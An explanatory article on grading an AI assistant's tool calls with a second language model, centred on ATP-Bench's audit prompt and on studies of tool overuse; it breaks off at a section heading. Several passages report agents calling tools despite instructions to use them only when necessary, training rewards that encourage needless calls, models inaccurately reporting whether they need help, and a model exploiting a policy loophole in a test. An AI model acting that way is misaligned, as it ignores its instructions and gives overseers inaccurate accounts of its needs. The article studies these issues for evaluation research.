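# Using a second language model to judge whether an AI assistant's tool calls are needed, well chosen and well placed

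## Tool calls inside a response, and why a second model grades them

A large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text. It cannot by itself look up today's weather, fetch a photograph from the web or run a program. Developers therefore give the model a list of tools, which are pieces of outside software, each with a name, a description and a set of inputs it accepts. When a request seems to need one of them, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request for the software to do something. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model calls a weather tool with "Paris" as the input. Anthropic's *How tool use works* notes that "The model never runs anything on its own," so the developer's program runs the tool and sends the temperature back. The model then writes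 its reply.

The model therefore decides when to call a tool, and it can call one for no good reason, pick one that cannot do the work, or make a sensible call in the wrong place. Researchers have begun to look for such mistakes by prompting a second language model to grade each call. The most fully developed version is in *ATP-Bench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test questions that require illustrated answers.

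### Calls written into a finished text

Suppose a user asks how to plait a four-strand loaf of bread and supplies a baking article with photographs. The assistant writes out the steps. Straight after the step that explains how the strands cross, it writes this, between a marker that opens the call and a marker that closes it:

`{"tool_name": "reference", "description": "The four strands after the first crossing", "params": {"img_index": "IMG#1-2"}}`

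The call is for the second photograph in the user's article. At the end of the recipe, after a line about letting the loaf cool, the assistant writes another call, this time to an image generator, for "a cosy kitchen with fresh bread on the table".

Each of these marked pieces of text is a tool tag. It holds one tool call, which consists of the tool's name, a description and the parameters (the inputs the tool needs). An interleaved response is an answer in which text alternates with images, or with the tags that will produce them. Liu and colleagues write it as an ordered sequence, R = {s₁, s₂, …, sₘ}, in which every element is either text or a tool call. A tag's place in the sequence determines where the image appears on the page.

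In *LLM-I* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes the whole answer, tags included, in a single pass. A parser (a small program that scans text for a known pattern) then finds each tag, reads the tool's name and sends the parameters to a search engine, an image generator, an image editor or a program that runs code. The returned image replaces the tag, so the reader sees an ordinary illustrated page. The placeholder idea goes back at least to *OpenLEAF* (2023), in which GPT-4 wrote stories and how-to guides with numbered image tags and a single image generator supplied every picture. GPT-4 had no choice of tool to make there, but a model with four or five tools does, so that choice also has to be graded.

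In the bread recipe, the photograph of the crossing strands shows which strand goes over which, which is hard to convey in words. The kitchen picture is only decoration. Both tags are correctly formed and would run without an error, so a program that checked only their form would pass both. A person or a model has to read the recipe to tell which picture is useful.

### Calls made one step at a time

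Tool calls also occur in a quite different setting, when a model acts as an agent. An agent works towards a goal in several steps and chooses each step based on the earlier ones. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) breaks a step into four parts: a thought, the choice of a tool, the input to that tool, and the observation, which is whatever the tool returns. The observation becomes context for the next step. The full record of steps is the agent's trajectory.

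Agents may also call tools by writing tags, as the recipe assistant does. In *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent calls a search engine or a Python interpreter this way. But the software runs the tool as soon as the tag appears and adds the result to the text the model continues from. The result can therefore change what the agent does next, whereas the call for the kitchen picture doesn't affect what the recipe assistant writes afterwards.

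For this reason, "the right point" for a call can mean its position in a finished text or its timing in an agent's work. In a text, the picture of the strands belongs beside the step about the strands and should not interrupt a sentence. The judge in *LLM-I* scores how naturally the tags sit in the text. For agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts a call as correct only if the agent picks the correct tool, supplies valid arguments and makes the call at the appropriate point in the trajectory. An agent that issues a refund before checking whether the customer is entitled to one has made its call too early. Some timing constraints are strict because one call needs the output of another. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) represents these as a graph with an arrow from each call to the calls that must wait for it. Other constraints are about efficiency.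 The judge's instructions in *LiveMACE* (2026), a test of trading agents, define good timing as efficient and free of redundant calls.

The two settings also differ in what a grader can fairly consider. A grader can read the whole recipe at once, since the reader will too. But an agent's search that found nothing may still have been sensible when the agent made it. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing graders of agents, therefore gives the grader of each step only the information the agent had at that step.

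### Why a model does the grading

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, and it can confirm that a tag has the correct form or that photograph IMG#1-2 exists. But it can reject valid answers that depart from the expected pattern, and it can't determine whether a kitchen picture helps a reader bake bread. People can judge whether the picture helps, but they are slow and expensive. The reference answers in ATP-Bench contain about 33,000 tool calls (7,702 questions at an average of 4.32 calls each), and fifteen annotators reviewed every one, which few teams could repeat for each new model they test.

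An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output against written criteria. Verma and colleagues trace the practice to 2023 work by Zheng and others, which showed that GPT-4's verdicts on open-ended conversation agreed strongly with human preferences. It also found that the order and length of the answers affected GPT-4's verdicts, and that GPT-4 favoured its own output. An LLM judge can apply a criterion that no simple rule captures, such as "the image must add something the text does not". However, its verdicts can vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises checking them closely against those of human experts.

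### What the final answer hides

A simpler plan would be to grade only the answer. If an agent's answer is correct, its tool calls were presumably good enough.

An agent that calls a tool and then answers correctly often didn't need the tool. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to name the material of a glove in a photograph. The agent writes and runs a short program before answering, but the program only reloads and displays the original photograph, without cropping or enlarging anything, and a model with no tools answers correctly at the first attempt. To find out how common this was, Guo, Yu and colleagues tested two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to manipulate images or to calculate. They ran each agent with its tools, ran it again under an instruction not to use them, and compared both runs with a separate model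 trained without any tool calls. At least one of the tool-free alternatives could also solve 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with tools.

These percentages show that a correct answer after a tool call is weak evidence that the call mattered. As Yang and colleagues point out, an agent can even search needlessly, ignore the result and still answer correctly. The percentages do not prove that the calls were worthless, because the study covers only two agents and uses a generous test, counting a problem as solvable without tools if either alternative gets it right.

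Sometimes the hidden call is harmful as well as wasteful. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk with seven tools and a scripted agent that always follows the correct procedure. A program then planted one fault at a time in the agent's runs. In one type of fault, the agent fetches the customer's order a second time instead of fetching the refund policy, and in another it pays a refund without checking eligibility. Four of the six fault types leave the agent's final reply unchanged.

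Mohammadi showed an LLM judge only the customer's request and that final reply. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these four types of fault, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often because the text it saw was identical. When the same model received every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 fault-free runs. The result was this clean partly because each faulty run had only one fault, which broke a written procedure. Whether a picture belongs in a recipe is a less definite question.

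Anthropic raises a reasonable objection to checking that an agent made particular calls in a particular order: agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee, so it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. This objection applies to a fixed list of steps. It is much weaker against a judge that assesses whether each call made sense, and the same article recommends model graders for assessing how an agent calls its tools. It is weaker still for an interleaved response, where the calls are part of the product, so the reader of the recipe sees the kitchen picture whether or not it helps.

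### Why one reference answer is too strict

Another way to grade calls is to prepare one good reference answer in advance and measure how closely the model's calls match it. This suits tasks with a single correct procedure, but even then the score depends on how matches are counted. One measure in *AgentJudgeBench* compares the two lists of calls position by position. Suppose the reference is to look up the order, check eligibility and issue the refund, and an agent reads the refund policy first and then does those three things. The agent scores zero because each expected call comes one place late. Another measure counts only how many of the expected tools appear anywhere in the list, so the same agent gets full marks.

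Loosening the count does not help if the reference is only one of several good answers. Kim and colleagues examined an existing benchmark that gives one reference trajectory per request and found that some requests had other, equally valid trajectories. They think writing down every valid trajectory would be prohibitively expensive. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result.

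There are even more acceptable ways to illustrate an answer. The recipe could show the strands in a photograph after the first crossing, in one drawing of all the crossings at the end of the step, or in the user's own photograph with arrows added. If a reference answer contained one of these, grading against it would count the others as errors. Liu and colleagues therefore treat their human-checked answers as good examples, not as the standard for every call, and their judge does not use them. But without a reference, a judge has to work out what good calls would have looked like from the request and the tool descriptions alone, which Verma and colleagues consider a fundamentally harder problem.

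### Judging the plan before any tool runs

The judge in ATP-Bench reads the tags before any software acts on them, so it grades planning (the decisions about what to call, with which inputs and where) and not execution. It can do this because a tag contains a good deal of information. For example, the judge can tell from the tag alone that a picture of a cosy kitchen will not explain how to plait dough.

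Liu and colleagues judge the plan separately from the finished pictures because search engines and image generators change. If the score depended on the pictures, a better image generator would raise it even if the model's decisions stayed the same. However, a judge that sees only the plan cannot detect when a well-worded search returns the wrong photograph. *LLM-I* uses one judge for each stage. The first reads the text and scores the tags from 1 to 5 on their placement and on the choice of tool and parameters. The second, which can process images, scores the finished page on each picture's quality, fit with the surrounding text and relevance to the task.

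A judge can assess all of an agent's tool calls before they run only if the agent can list them in advance, as the models in *AgentJudgeBench* do. When the next call depends on what the last one returned, the judge has no complete plan to read until the tools have run.

### Precision and recall

A model can make bad tool calls or fail to make calls that the answer needs. The usual measures of these errors are precision, the share of the model's calls that were good, and recall, the share of the needed calls that it made. Both names come from information retrieval.

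precision = good calls made ÷ all calls made

recall = needed calls made ÷ all needed calls

Suppose the bread recipe also needed a picture of how to tuck in the ends, and the assistant left it out. One of the assistant's two calls was good, so precision is 1/2. It asked for one of the two pictures the recipe needed, so recall is also 1/2. Deleting the kitchen picture would raise precision to 1 and leave recall unchanged.

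A model can do well on either measure at the expense of the other. It can make few bad calls by almost never calling a tool, or leave little out by illustrating every sentence. Anthropic ran into this problem when it built tests for web search in Claude. A model that searches for nearly everything would score well on a test with only questions that need a search. The team therefore included both questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Finding the balance took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the test.

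Recall is also harder to judge than precision. A judge can assess precision by checking each tag in the response, but to assess recall it has to find calls that are missing. The denominator of recall, the number of needed calls, also depends on someone's view of what a complete answer would contain. ATP-Bench uses separate judges for the two measures, a Precision Inspector that examines every tag in the response and a Recall Inspector that looks for places where a tag should have been.

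## The audit prompt: what the judge reads, checks and returns

The 7,702 questions in ATP-Bench fall into eight categories: academic papers, instruction manuals, recipes, fashion, home renovation, products, travel and encyclopedia topics. Liu and colleagues picked these because users are likely to expect pictures in the answers. Each question comes with about two documents on average, which together contain about nine pictures. In 1,592 questions, the user also attaches a picture, such as a portrait with a request for fashion advice. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions from the documents. Ten annotators then removed about 5% of them because the wording was unclear, the question was unrelated to the attached picture, or the answer did not need pictures.

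The model under test receives the question, the documents and a label for every picture, such as IMG#2-1 for the first picture in the second document. It has to write a response that interleaves text and pictures, with the help of five tools. These can reuse a supplied picture (reference), fetch one from the web (search), generate a new one (diffusion), alter a supplied one (edit) or draw a chart from data (code). The model's instructions describe what each tool is for and forbid some layouts, such as a picture in the middle of a sentence. Liu and colleagues tested ten models, from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro down to small open models such as LLaMA-3.2-11B. All ten are behind the leading models of December 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the default judge, and no tool runs while it grades the responses.

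### Six checks for every call

The Precision Inspector's prompt appears in an appendix to the first version of the ATP-Bench paper but not in the later version. In fewer than 200 words, it gives the model its role, instructs it to evaluate every tool tag in the response (with "EVERY" in capitals), lists six checks, and ends with a format for the verdicts. The verdicts, like the tool tags, use JSON, a standard way of writing data as labelled fields so that a program can read it.

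| Check | What the judge has to decide | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1a Necessity | Would the picture add information, speed up understanding or make a structure clear? | Pass or fail |
| 2a Tool choice | Does the job fall within the chosen tool's capability boundary? | Pass or fail |
| 1b Semantic position | Is the call next to the text it serves? | 2 perfect, 1 slightly late, 0 disconnected |
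| 1c Structural integrity | Does the call leave sentences and paragraphs whole? | 2 clean, 1 forced split, 0 severe disruption |
| 2b Parameters | Are the inputs right, such as the picture's label or the search words? | 2 perfect, 1 minor omission, 0 wrong |
| 2c Format | Is the tag correctly written? | 2 correct, 0 broken |

The checks closely follow the rules that human annotators applied to the benchmark's reference answers. The annotators kept a call only if its picture would materially improve understanding, its parameters were correct and it came straight after the relevant text. They also repaired broken tags and replaced badly chosen tools. The judge model does much the same job from far shorter instructions, which leave some of the marks open to interpretation. For example, a call with a "minor" omission in its parameters scores 1, but the prompt doesn't include an example of a minor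 omission.

Format is the only check that requires no judgement about the content, and the audit prompt covers it most briefly, in a single line at the end of the list. By contrast, *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) includes a prompt for judging an agent's trajectory that makes format the first check and labels it critical. The judge has to list every explicit format requirement in the agent's instructions and verify each one, including the exact closing marker at the end of a plan.

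A broken tag is also a serious fault in ATP-Bench, because software cannot run a call it cannot parse. The prompt for the Chief Judge, which grades the whole response, lists unclosed tags among the signs of a completely broken response. A small parser could find such faults exactly, so the language model would be needed only for the five checks that involve reading the answer.

### Why two checks act as gates

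Necessity and tool choice are gates. The judge records a call as having "SURVIVED" only if it passes both.

The kitchen picture in the bread recipe shows why gates are useful. It fails on necessity, but an image generator is a suitable tool for drawing an imaginary kitchen, the tag sits between paragraphs, and its description and format are fine. If every check were worth two points and the judge added them up, the picture would get 10 out of 12, or 83%, even though it doesn't help anyone bake bread. Because necessity is a gate, the picture fails outright. Tool choice is the other gate. A carefully worded request to an image generator for a street map of Kyoto would still produce an invented map, so good wording should not make up for the wrong tool.

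The disadvantage is that the result depends heavily on two yes-or-no verdicts. If the judge wrongly decides that a picture is unnecessary, the call fails whatever its other marks. Necessity also has no middle mark for a picture that helps a little, although position, layout and parameters all have one. For all ten models, the judge failed more calls on necessity than on tool choice. For GPT-5, about 19% of calls failed on necessity and about 4% on tool choice.

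### One record for each call

The judge returns a list with one record per call. For the kitchen picture, the second call in the recipe, the record might look like this:

```
{
  "tool_index": 2,
  "tool_tag_content": "(the full tag for the kitchen picture)",
  "1a_necessity_pass": false,
  "2a_tool_choice_pass": true,
  "SURVIVED": false,
  "scores": {"1b": 2, "1c": 2, "2b": 2, "2c": 2}
}
```

The first two fields identify the call being judged, so a developer can go straight to the tag that failed. A program can also check whether the judge skipped a tag by comparing the number of records with the number of tags. The SURVIVED field can be derived from the two fields above it, but it can serve as a consistency check, because a mismatch means the judge's answers are inconsistent.

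Because the fields are always the same, a program can also collect one kind of verdict across thousands of responses. For InternVL3.5-14B, a small open model, the judge found that 88.51% of the model's calls used a suitable tool but only 27.95% were correctly formatted. Developers can see from these two figures that they need to work on how the model writes tags, which a single overall score would not have shown.

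With a separate record for each call, the judge can miss a fault that lies in the combination of calls. If the recipe contained two nearly identical photographs of the crossing strands, both could pass, because either would be useful without the other. The judge reads the whole response and might notice the repetition, but the prompt contains no instruction to look for duplicates and no rule for which of the two should fail.

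Because the judge needs no reference answer, a developer can apply the prompt to a new request without first paying someone to write a good answer. However, the record has no field for reasons, so the developer can see that a picture failed on necessity but has to guess why.

### Marks for calls that fail a gate

The paper and its prompt differ on whether a failed call still gets detailed marks. In the body of the paper, Liu and colleagues write that the judge gives these marks, from 0 to 2, to calls that have passed both gates. The prompt has no such restriction, and its sample output includes a call that fails on tool choice and has SURVIVED set to false, but still gets 2 on all four remaining checks.

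The published results suggest that the judge followed the sample and marked parameters even for some calls that had failed a gate. It passed 80.64% of GPT-5's calls on necessity and 82.74% on parameters, and 70.21% of the calls passed all six checks. If it had marked parameters only for calls that passed both gates, at most 80.64% of calls would have reached that check. At most 82.74% of those, or 66.7% of all calls, could then have passed all six checks, which is less than the reported 70.21%. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o lead to the same contradiction. This reasoning assumes that each percentage is a plain share of calls.

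This doesn't change whether a call passes overall, but it affects anyone who reuses the marks. The kitchen picture's record contains four 2s, so a program that added up the scores without first reading the SURVIVED field would count it as an excellent call. The extra marks still help to find out what went wrong. Here they show that the assistant wrote and placed the tag properly and that its only mistake was asking for the picture at all.

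### The Lake Suwa example

The first version of the paper also prints a complete response with the judge's report on it. A user uploads a photograph of a lake, says it looks familiar, perhaps from an anime, and asks to hear more. The supplied document is an encyclopedia article on Lake Suwa in Japan, the model for the town of Itomori in the film *Your Name*. In a response containing four tool calls, the assistant identifies the lake, explains its connection with the film, describes the ridges that form in its winter ice, and finishes with its other appearances in popular culture.

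The first call follows the opening paragraph and uses the reference tool to show a wide view of the lake with the town and mountains around it. The judge passed the call at both gates, reasoning that a view from above would add visual information. It also gave the call full marks for position, layout and format, but 0 for parameters, because the assistant had written the picture's index as 0 instead of IMG#1-1.

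Software that looks up pictures by their labels would find nothing under "0", so the reader would get no picture, even though the assistant's meaning is easy to guess because many programming languages count from zero. The mistake also shows why parameters and format need separate checks, because the tag is valid JSON with a wrong value. The Chief Judge was more lenient, calling the mistake non-critical and giving the whole response 80 out of 100.

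The second call comes after the paragraph about the film and searches the web for a comparison of Lake Suwa and Itomori. The judge gave it full marks because a side-by-side comparison would make the explanation clearer. This is probably the most useful of the four calls, since the user wanted to know where the lake had appeared before.

The third call is a search for a picture of the ice ridges, placed after the paragraph on how they form. It also got full marks, which seems fair because most readers will never have seen such a ridge.

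The fourth call is a search for the Suwa Grand Shrine and its Onbashira festival. The judge passed it because the picture would show what happens at the festival, and again gave full marks. This verdict looks more generous, since the user had asked about the lake and the response mentions the festival in only one sentence, at the end of a passage on popular culture. But the necessity check is whether a picture would add something to the text, and a picture of an unfamiliar festival nearly always would. Three of the four calls passed every check, so the response's Success Rate is 75%.

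The printed prompt does not list the other material the judge reads, and it refers to the tools' capability boundaries without stating them. The report gives some clues, though. The judge evidently had the response, and it must also have had the picture labels, since it identified the correct one for the lake picture. It may have had the picture too. The tag mentions only a "wide view", so the judge either got the elevated perspective from the photograph or made it up.

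The report contains reasons, but the printed JSON has no field for them. Either the working prompt was fuller than the printed one, or Liu and colleagues edited the report for publication. A developer who wants to reuse the prompt should therefore add the question, the labelled documents, the response and the capability boundaries, and ask for a reason with each verdict.

### What the judge cannot see

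The Precision Inspector has nothing to mark in a response without tags, and none of its six checks tests whether the surrounding text is true. A picture could pass all six while illustrating a false statement about the lake.

The largest gap in the audit is that the judge reads only the plan and never sees the pictures. If the search for a comparison of Lake Suwa and Itomori returned a film poster, the call would still get full marks. For the diffusion and edit tools, the judge likewise sees the request for a picture but not the result. A call to the code tool contains only the type of diagram and a description of the data. When Liu and colleagues ran the tools in a separate test, GPT-5 wrote the plotting program from that description, so a mistake in the program could appear only after the judge had finished.

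The reference tool differs because its picture already exists. A judge that receives the documents' pictures can look up IMG#1-2 and find that it shows a finished loaf, not the crossing strands. If the judge receives only the text, it has to rely on the description in the tag, which the model under test wrote. This could affect a large share of the verdicts, since the models whose tool use Liu and colleagues charted called the reference tool in over 90% of their responses.

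The separate test gives a rough idea of what readers would have seen. Liu and colleagues ran every tool call in 100 responses from each model and had people count the redundant, irrelevant or low-quality pictures. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.59 per response and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, although the Precision Inspector had passed about three-quarters of each model's calls. Even Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest share of passing calls, averaged 0.82.

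Some of these unsuitable pictures were unnecessary from the start, so the tools did not cause every problem. A judge can detect unnecessary pictures from the plan. A model that makes more calls also has more chances to add an unsuitable picture. A low count can be misleading too. InternVL3.5-14B averaged only 0.08 unsuitable pictures per response, largely because so many of its tags were too badly written to produce a picture.

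## Judging whether a call was needed

Suppose a user asks how much £1,000 will be worth after ten years in a savings account that pays 5% interest a year. The assistant calls a code tool, which calculates and charts the balance at the end of each year. The reply contains the chart and the final figure, £1,628.89. Researchers who grade tool calls would disagree about whether the assistant needed the tool, because they define need differently.

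| A call is necessary if... | Verdict on the savings chart |
|---|---|
| the picture helps the reader | Necessary: the chart shows the balance growing faster each year |
| a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool | Unnecessary: a competent model can work out 1,000 × 1.05¹⁰ |
| this particular model answers wrongly without the tool | Necessary for a model that slips in the multiplication, unnecessary for one that does not |
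| the tool improves this model's answer | Necessary only if the model would have slipped and the program is right |
| the gain in reliability is worth the cost | Depends on the model's error rate, the harm an error does and the price of a call |

A judge can try to apply the helpful-picture and competent-model tests just by reading. The other three tests depend on how the particular assistant performs without the tool, which someone has to measure.

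### Whether the picture helps the reader

ATP-Bench counts a picture as necessary if it helps the reader in any of three ways. It can show details that are hard to describe, such as how two strands of dough cross. It can speed up understanding, especially of spatial tasks and work done by hand. Or it can make a structure visible, as a diagram of a machine's parts does. The savings chart easily meets this standard, even though £1,628.89 already answers the question.

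Liu and colleagues describe this test more strictly in some places than in others. In the body of the paper, a picture must have "clear added value over text", and in an appendix it must provide "essential" information, faster understanding or a clearer structure. The judge's prompt lists the three grounds without either qualifier. The festival picture in the Lake Suwa response passed under this looser wording, but it might well have failed if the judge had been told to look for essential information.

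The same three grounds also determine which questions belong in the benchmark, so the judge mainly has to decide whether a particular picture adds something to the answer, and rarely whether the answer should have pictures at all.

Even so, necessity and parameters are the two hardest checks for strong models. The share of calls that passed the necessity check ranged from 44.99% for LLaMA-3.2-11B to 89.68% for Gemini 3 Pro. Necessity had the lowest pass rate of the six checks for each of the seven models with the highest Success Rates, except Qwen3-VL-Plus, which did worse on parameters. The other four checks all had pass rates above 92% for these seven models.

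The necessity check separated a poor model from the rest better than it separated good models from each other. Five models had necessity rates between 80.50% and 82.07%, although their Success Rates ranged from 64.67% to 75.48%. LLaMA-3.2-11B was far below them because it often asked for decorative pictures. Most often it made no calls in a response, which does not lower its necessity rate.

### Whether a competent model could manage without the tool

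Yang and colleagues use a much stricter test, in which a call counts as needed only if it makes a correct answer possible. Their judge is GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, and they used its verdicts to train an agent. For each call, the judge receives the user's question, the type of tool and its input. It returns true or false, with a reason of one or two sentences.

Under the prompt, a call passes only when a competent model "cannot answer the question correctly without using this tool", with "(at some point)" added in brackets. Calls made for convenience, such as "trivial arithmetic, formatting, double-checking", do not count as needed. The judge must also ignore whether the input looks reasonable by itself, so a well-worded web search for help with an algebra problem still fails.

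The savings call fails this test because a competent model can do the arithmetic. It would also fail if the assistant had already worked out the figure and ran the program only to confirm it. The prompt mentions double-checking, but the definition in the body of the paper mentions only trivial arithmetic and formatting. A judge given that definition would therefore be more lenient.

The prompt does not define "competent". Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as the agent. If the judge takes "competent" to mean as good as the leading models, it will mark some calls as unnecessary even though a small model needs them. The judge also cannot see the agent's earlier steps, so if an agent ran the same search twice, both calls could pass because the question requires a search.

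These weaknesses mattered less in the study itself. Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to stop the agent from searching the web when it was given a maths problem, and a judge can recognise that mistake from the question and the type of tool. They describe their judge as a practical choice, not a definitive standard of necessity.

### Running the model without its tools

Researchers can test whether a call was needed by taking the tool away and checking whether the model still gets the answer right. Guo, Yu and colleagues did this with their two visual agents. Other groups have used the same idea to define necessity separately for each model and question.

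Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, speak of tool overuse when a model calls a tool for a question it could have answered correctly without one. They measure it with a short formula:

overuse rate = α × β

Here α is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly without tools, and β is the share of those questions on which it calls a tool anyway. If a model can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly without tools but calls one on 40 of those 80, then α is 0.8, β is 0.5 and the overuse rate is 40%.

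A weak model can have a low overuse rate because it often needs tools. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the overuse rate was 66.20% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30.25% for Mistral-7B. The difference is partly due to Mistral-7B solving only 50.57% of the problems without tools, while Llama-3.1-8B solved 82.26%. Dividing the overuse rates by these figures gives a β of about 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 60% for Mistral-7B.

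Qian and colleagues also gave 50 of these problems to each of two agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT. They chose problems solvable without tools and instructed the agents to use tools only when necessary. XAgent still made 35 calls to its file system and 7 to Python, and AgentGPT made 16 calls to write code. In one case, AgentGPT called the code tool after producing the answer.

To reduce overuse, Qian and colleagues trained five open models on worked solutions that explain at every step why a tool is or isn't used. Tool use fell by 24% on average, and performance rose by 37% over the best alternative. But when users left out details that the assistant needed, four of the five models asked the user more questions than before, which count as tool calls in this study. A model that judges necessity better may therefore make more calls on some tasks.

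Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, use the same definition of necessity but control how hard the tasks are. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 2,700 test tasks of 18 types, which cover three reasons for needing a tool:

- The calculation may be too large. A model can probably manage 235 × 48, but not arithmetic with numbers in the trillions.
- The model may not know the fact. It knows the capital of France, but it cannot know anything about a place that the researchers invented.
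- The procedure may be too long to follow without a slip. Predicting what a one-line program prints is easy, whereas tracing a program through 20 rounds is not.

Each type of task has an easy, a medium and a hard level. (The similarly named Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, study a different decision: whether to call a tool, ask the user a follow-up question or admit that the available tools cannot help.)

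Sun and colleagues tested six open models, and all used tools freely. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When told that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly, the models made fewer calls, but they also skipped calls they needed. On average across the six models, each call avoided lowered accuracy nearly three times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones.

The models' hidden states nevertheless contained usable information about when a model needed the tool. Hidden states are lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads a prompt. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers, before the model had written a word, whether the model would fail without the tool. Given one task that needed the tool and one that did not, the classifier correctly ranked the first as more likely to need it 89% to 96% of the time, depending on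 the model. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers then used each prediction to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." The models made 38% fewer calls, and accuracy fell by only 1.7 percentage points.

### Needing help and getting it

A model can need help and still get none from the tool. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, therefore measure need and utility separately. They run each model without the tool, with the tool on every question, and with a free choice. A model needs the tool if its score without it falls below an acceptable level. The utility of the tool is the difference between the two scores:

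utility = score with the tool − score without the tool

Wu and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. In one task, the models had to describe 500 people, places and other things that had come up in real chat logs. An LLM judge split each description into separate claims and checked them on the web, and the score was the share of correct claims. Wu and colleagues sorted the scores into low, middle and high (90% or above), and counted a low or middle score as a need for search.

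GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, needed search for 350 of the 500 descriptions. Searching moved only 44% of these into a higher band. Of the 150 descriptions that were already good, 32% dropped into a lower band after a search. A judge that approves every search the model "needed" would approve many that did not help, though the model could hardly have predicted this before searching.

The models often made poor choices about when to search. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B never searched and scored 0.70, but it scored 0.83 when it had to search every time. Llama-3.2-3B always searched and scored 0.70. Searching only where it helped, on 57% of the questions, would have raised its score to 0.83. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 with search every time. Using the better option for each question would have given it a score of 0.94.

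No assistant could fully reach these best scores, because they rely on hindsight. They also make the potential benefit look larger than it is, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run. Picking the better of two answers would raise its average even if search made no difference.

### Why models call tools they do not need

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, looked for the causes of unnecessary calls. They had each model try every GSM8K problem eight times without tools and counted a problem as simple for that model if the model solved it in at least four attempts. They then offered the models a Python tool. Six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, called it about as often on simple problems (0.53 times per problem on average) as on complex ones (0.58 times).

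With the tool available, these six models' average accuracy rose from 16.42% to 45.97% on complex problems but fell from 93.20% to 86.40% on simple ones. Part of both changes may come from how Zeng and colleagues sorted the problems. If a model solved a problem five times out of eight by luck, the problem counted as simple, and the model would probably do worse on it in a second test. But luck cannot explain the largest drop, from 88.58% to 39.43% for the small model Llama-3.2-3B.

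One cause, according to Zeng and colleagues, is that models misjudge which problems they can solve without tools. To measure this ability, they had models attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools. When given tools, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls even on problems it had solved more than 90% of the time without them, and often made no call on problems it had almost never solved. They then trained models on pairs of responses to the same problem, favouring the response with few calls over the one with many. Tool calls fell by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, a model trained to use Python for maths, and by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose slightly for both.

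The other cause is the way developers train models to use tools. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and receives a reward for good ones. If the reward depends only on the final answer, an unnecessary call doesn't reduce it. During such training, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8. Zeng and colleagues then continued the training with a small penalty for each call in a correct response. Calls fell by 66.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy fell by about one percentage point for the smaller model and rose by about one point for the larger one.

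These reductions are large, but they all come from maths problems with a Python tool. Searching the web for recent news is different, because the model may have no way to detect that a fact has changed.

### What a judge can and cannot know

An LLM judge that reads a finished response does not have the results of these comparison runs. If the test depends on what the assistant could have done alone, the judge has to guess what the answer would have been without the tool.

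A judge can easily guess whether some calls were needed. Any model has to look up today's weather or the status of a customer's order, but it doesn't need a web search to add 20 and 20. A judge can also recognise a call that comes after the answer, as in the AgentGPT example. Guessing is much harder for tasks like those at the medium level of When2Tool, which the same model solves only some of the time.

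The judge is usually a different model from the assistant, so its own knowledge can lead it to misjudge whether the assistant needed to search. On the description task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.58. A judge with as much knowledge as GPT-5.5 might treat a fact as common knowledge and mark a search for it as unnecessary, even though Llama-3.2-3B needed that search. If the judge has less knowledge than the assistant, it might approve a search for something the assistant could have answered without one.

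Assistants do not reliably report whether they need a tool. When Wu and colleagues asked models whether they knew the answer or needed help, the replies often did not match the models' actual performance. The researchers' classifier, which read the models' hidden states, predicted need better than the replies did for most of the open models. It could not reliably predict utility, which also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. A judge that reads only text cannot use such a classifier because it has no access to hidden states.

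If the developer can run the assistant again, it is better to have it answer the same question several times without the tool and give the judge the results. If the assistant gets the savings figure right in 19 attempts out of 20, the judge can use that result instead of guessing what the assistant can do. This takes extra computing time and works best for questions with a checkable answer.

The test in ATP-Bench largely avoids this difficulty, because whether a picture helps the reader does not depend on the assistant's knowledge. But the judge has to make assumptions about the reader. A picture of crossing strands helps someone who has never plaited dough and adds little for a professional baker, and the judge is given only the request, which may not show how experienced the reader is.

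### Double-checking and the price of a call

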